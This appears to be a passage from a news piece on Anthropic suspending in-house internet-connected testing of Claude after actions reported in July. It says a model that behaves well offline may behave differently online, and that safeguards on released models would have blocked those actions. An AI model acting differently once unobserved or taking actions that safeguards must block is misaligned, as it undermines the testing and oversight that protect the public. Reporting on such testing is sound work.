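One drawback of the suspension is that some of the affected tests used the internet on purpose, to measure how Claude performs real tasks. A model that behaves well offline may behave differently once a customer connects it to the internet. Anthropic has said that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the actions it reported in July. Those safeguards now have to protect the public from models that the company has temporarily stopped testing in-house on the live internet.
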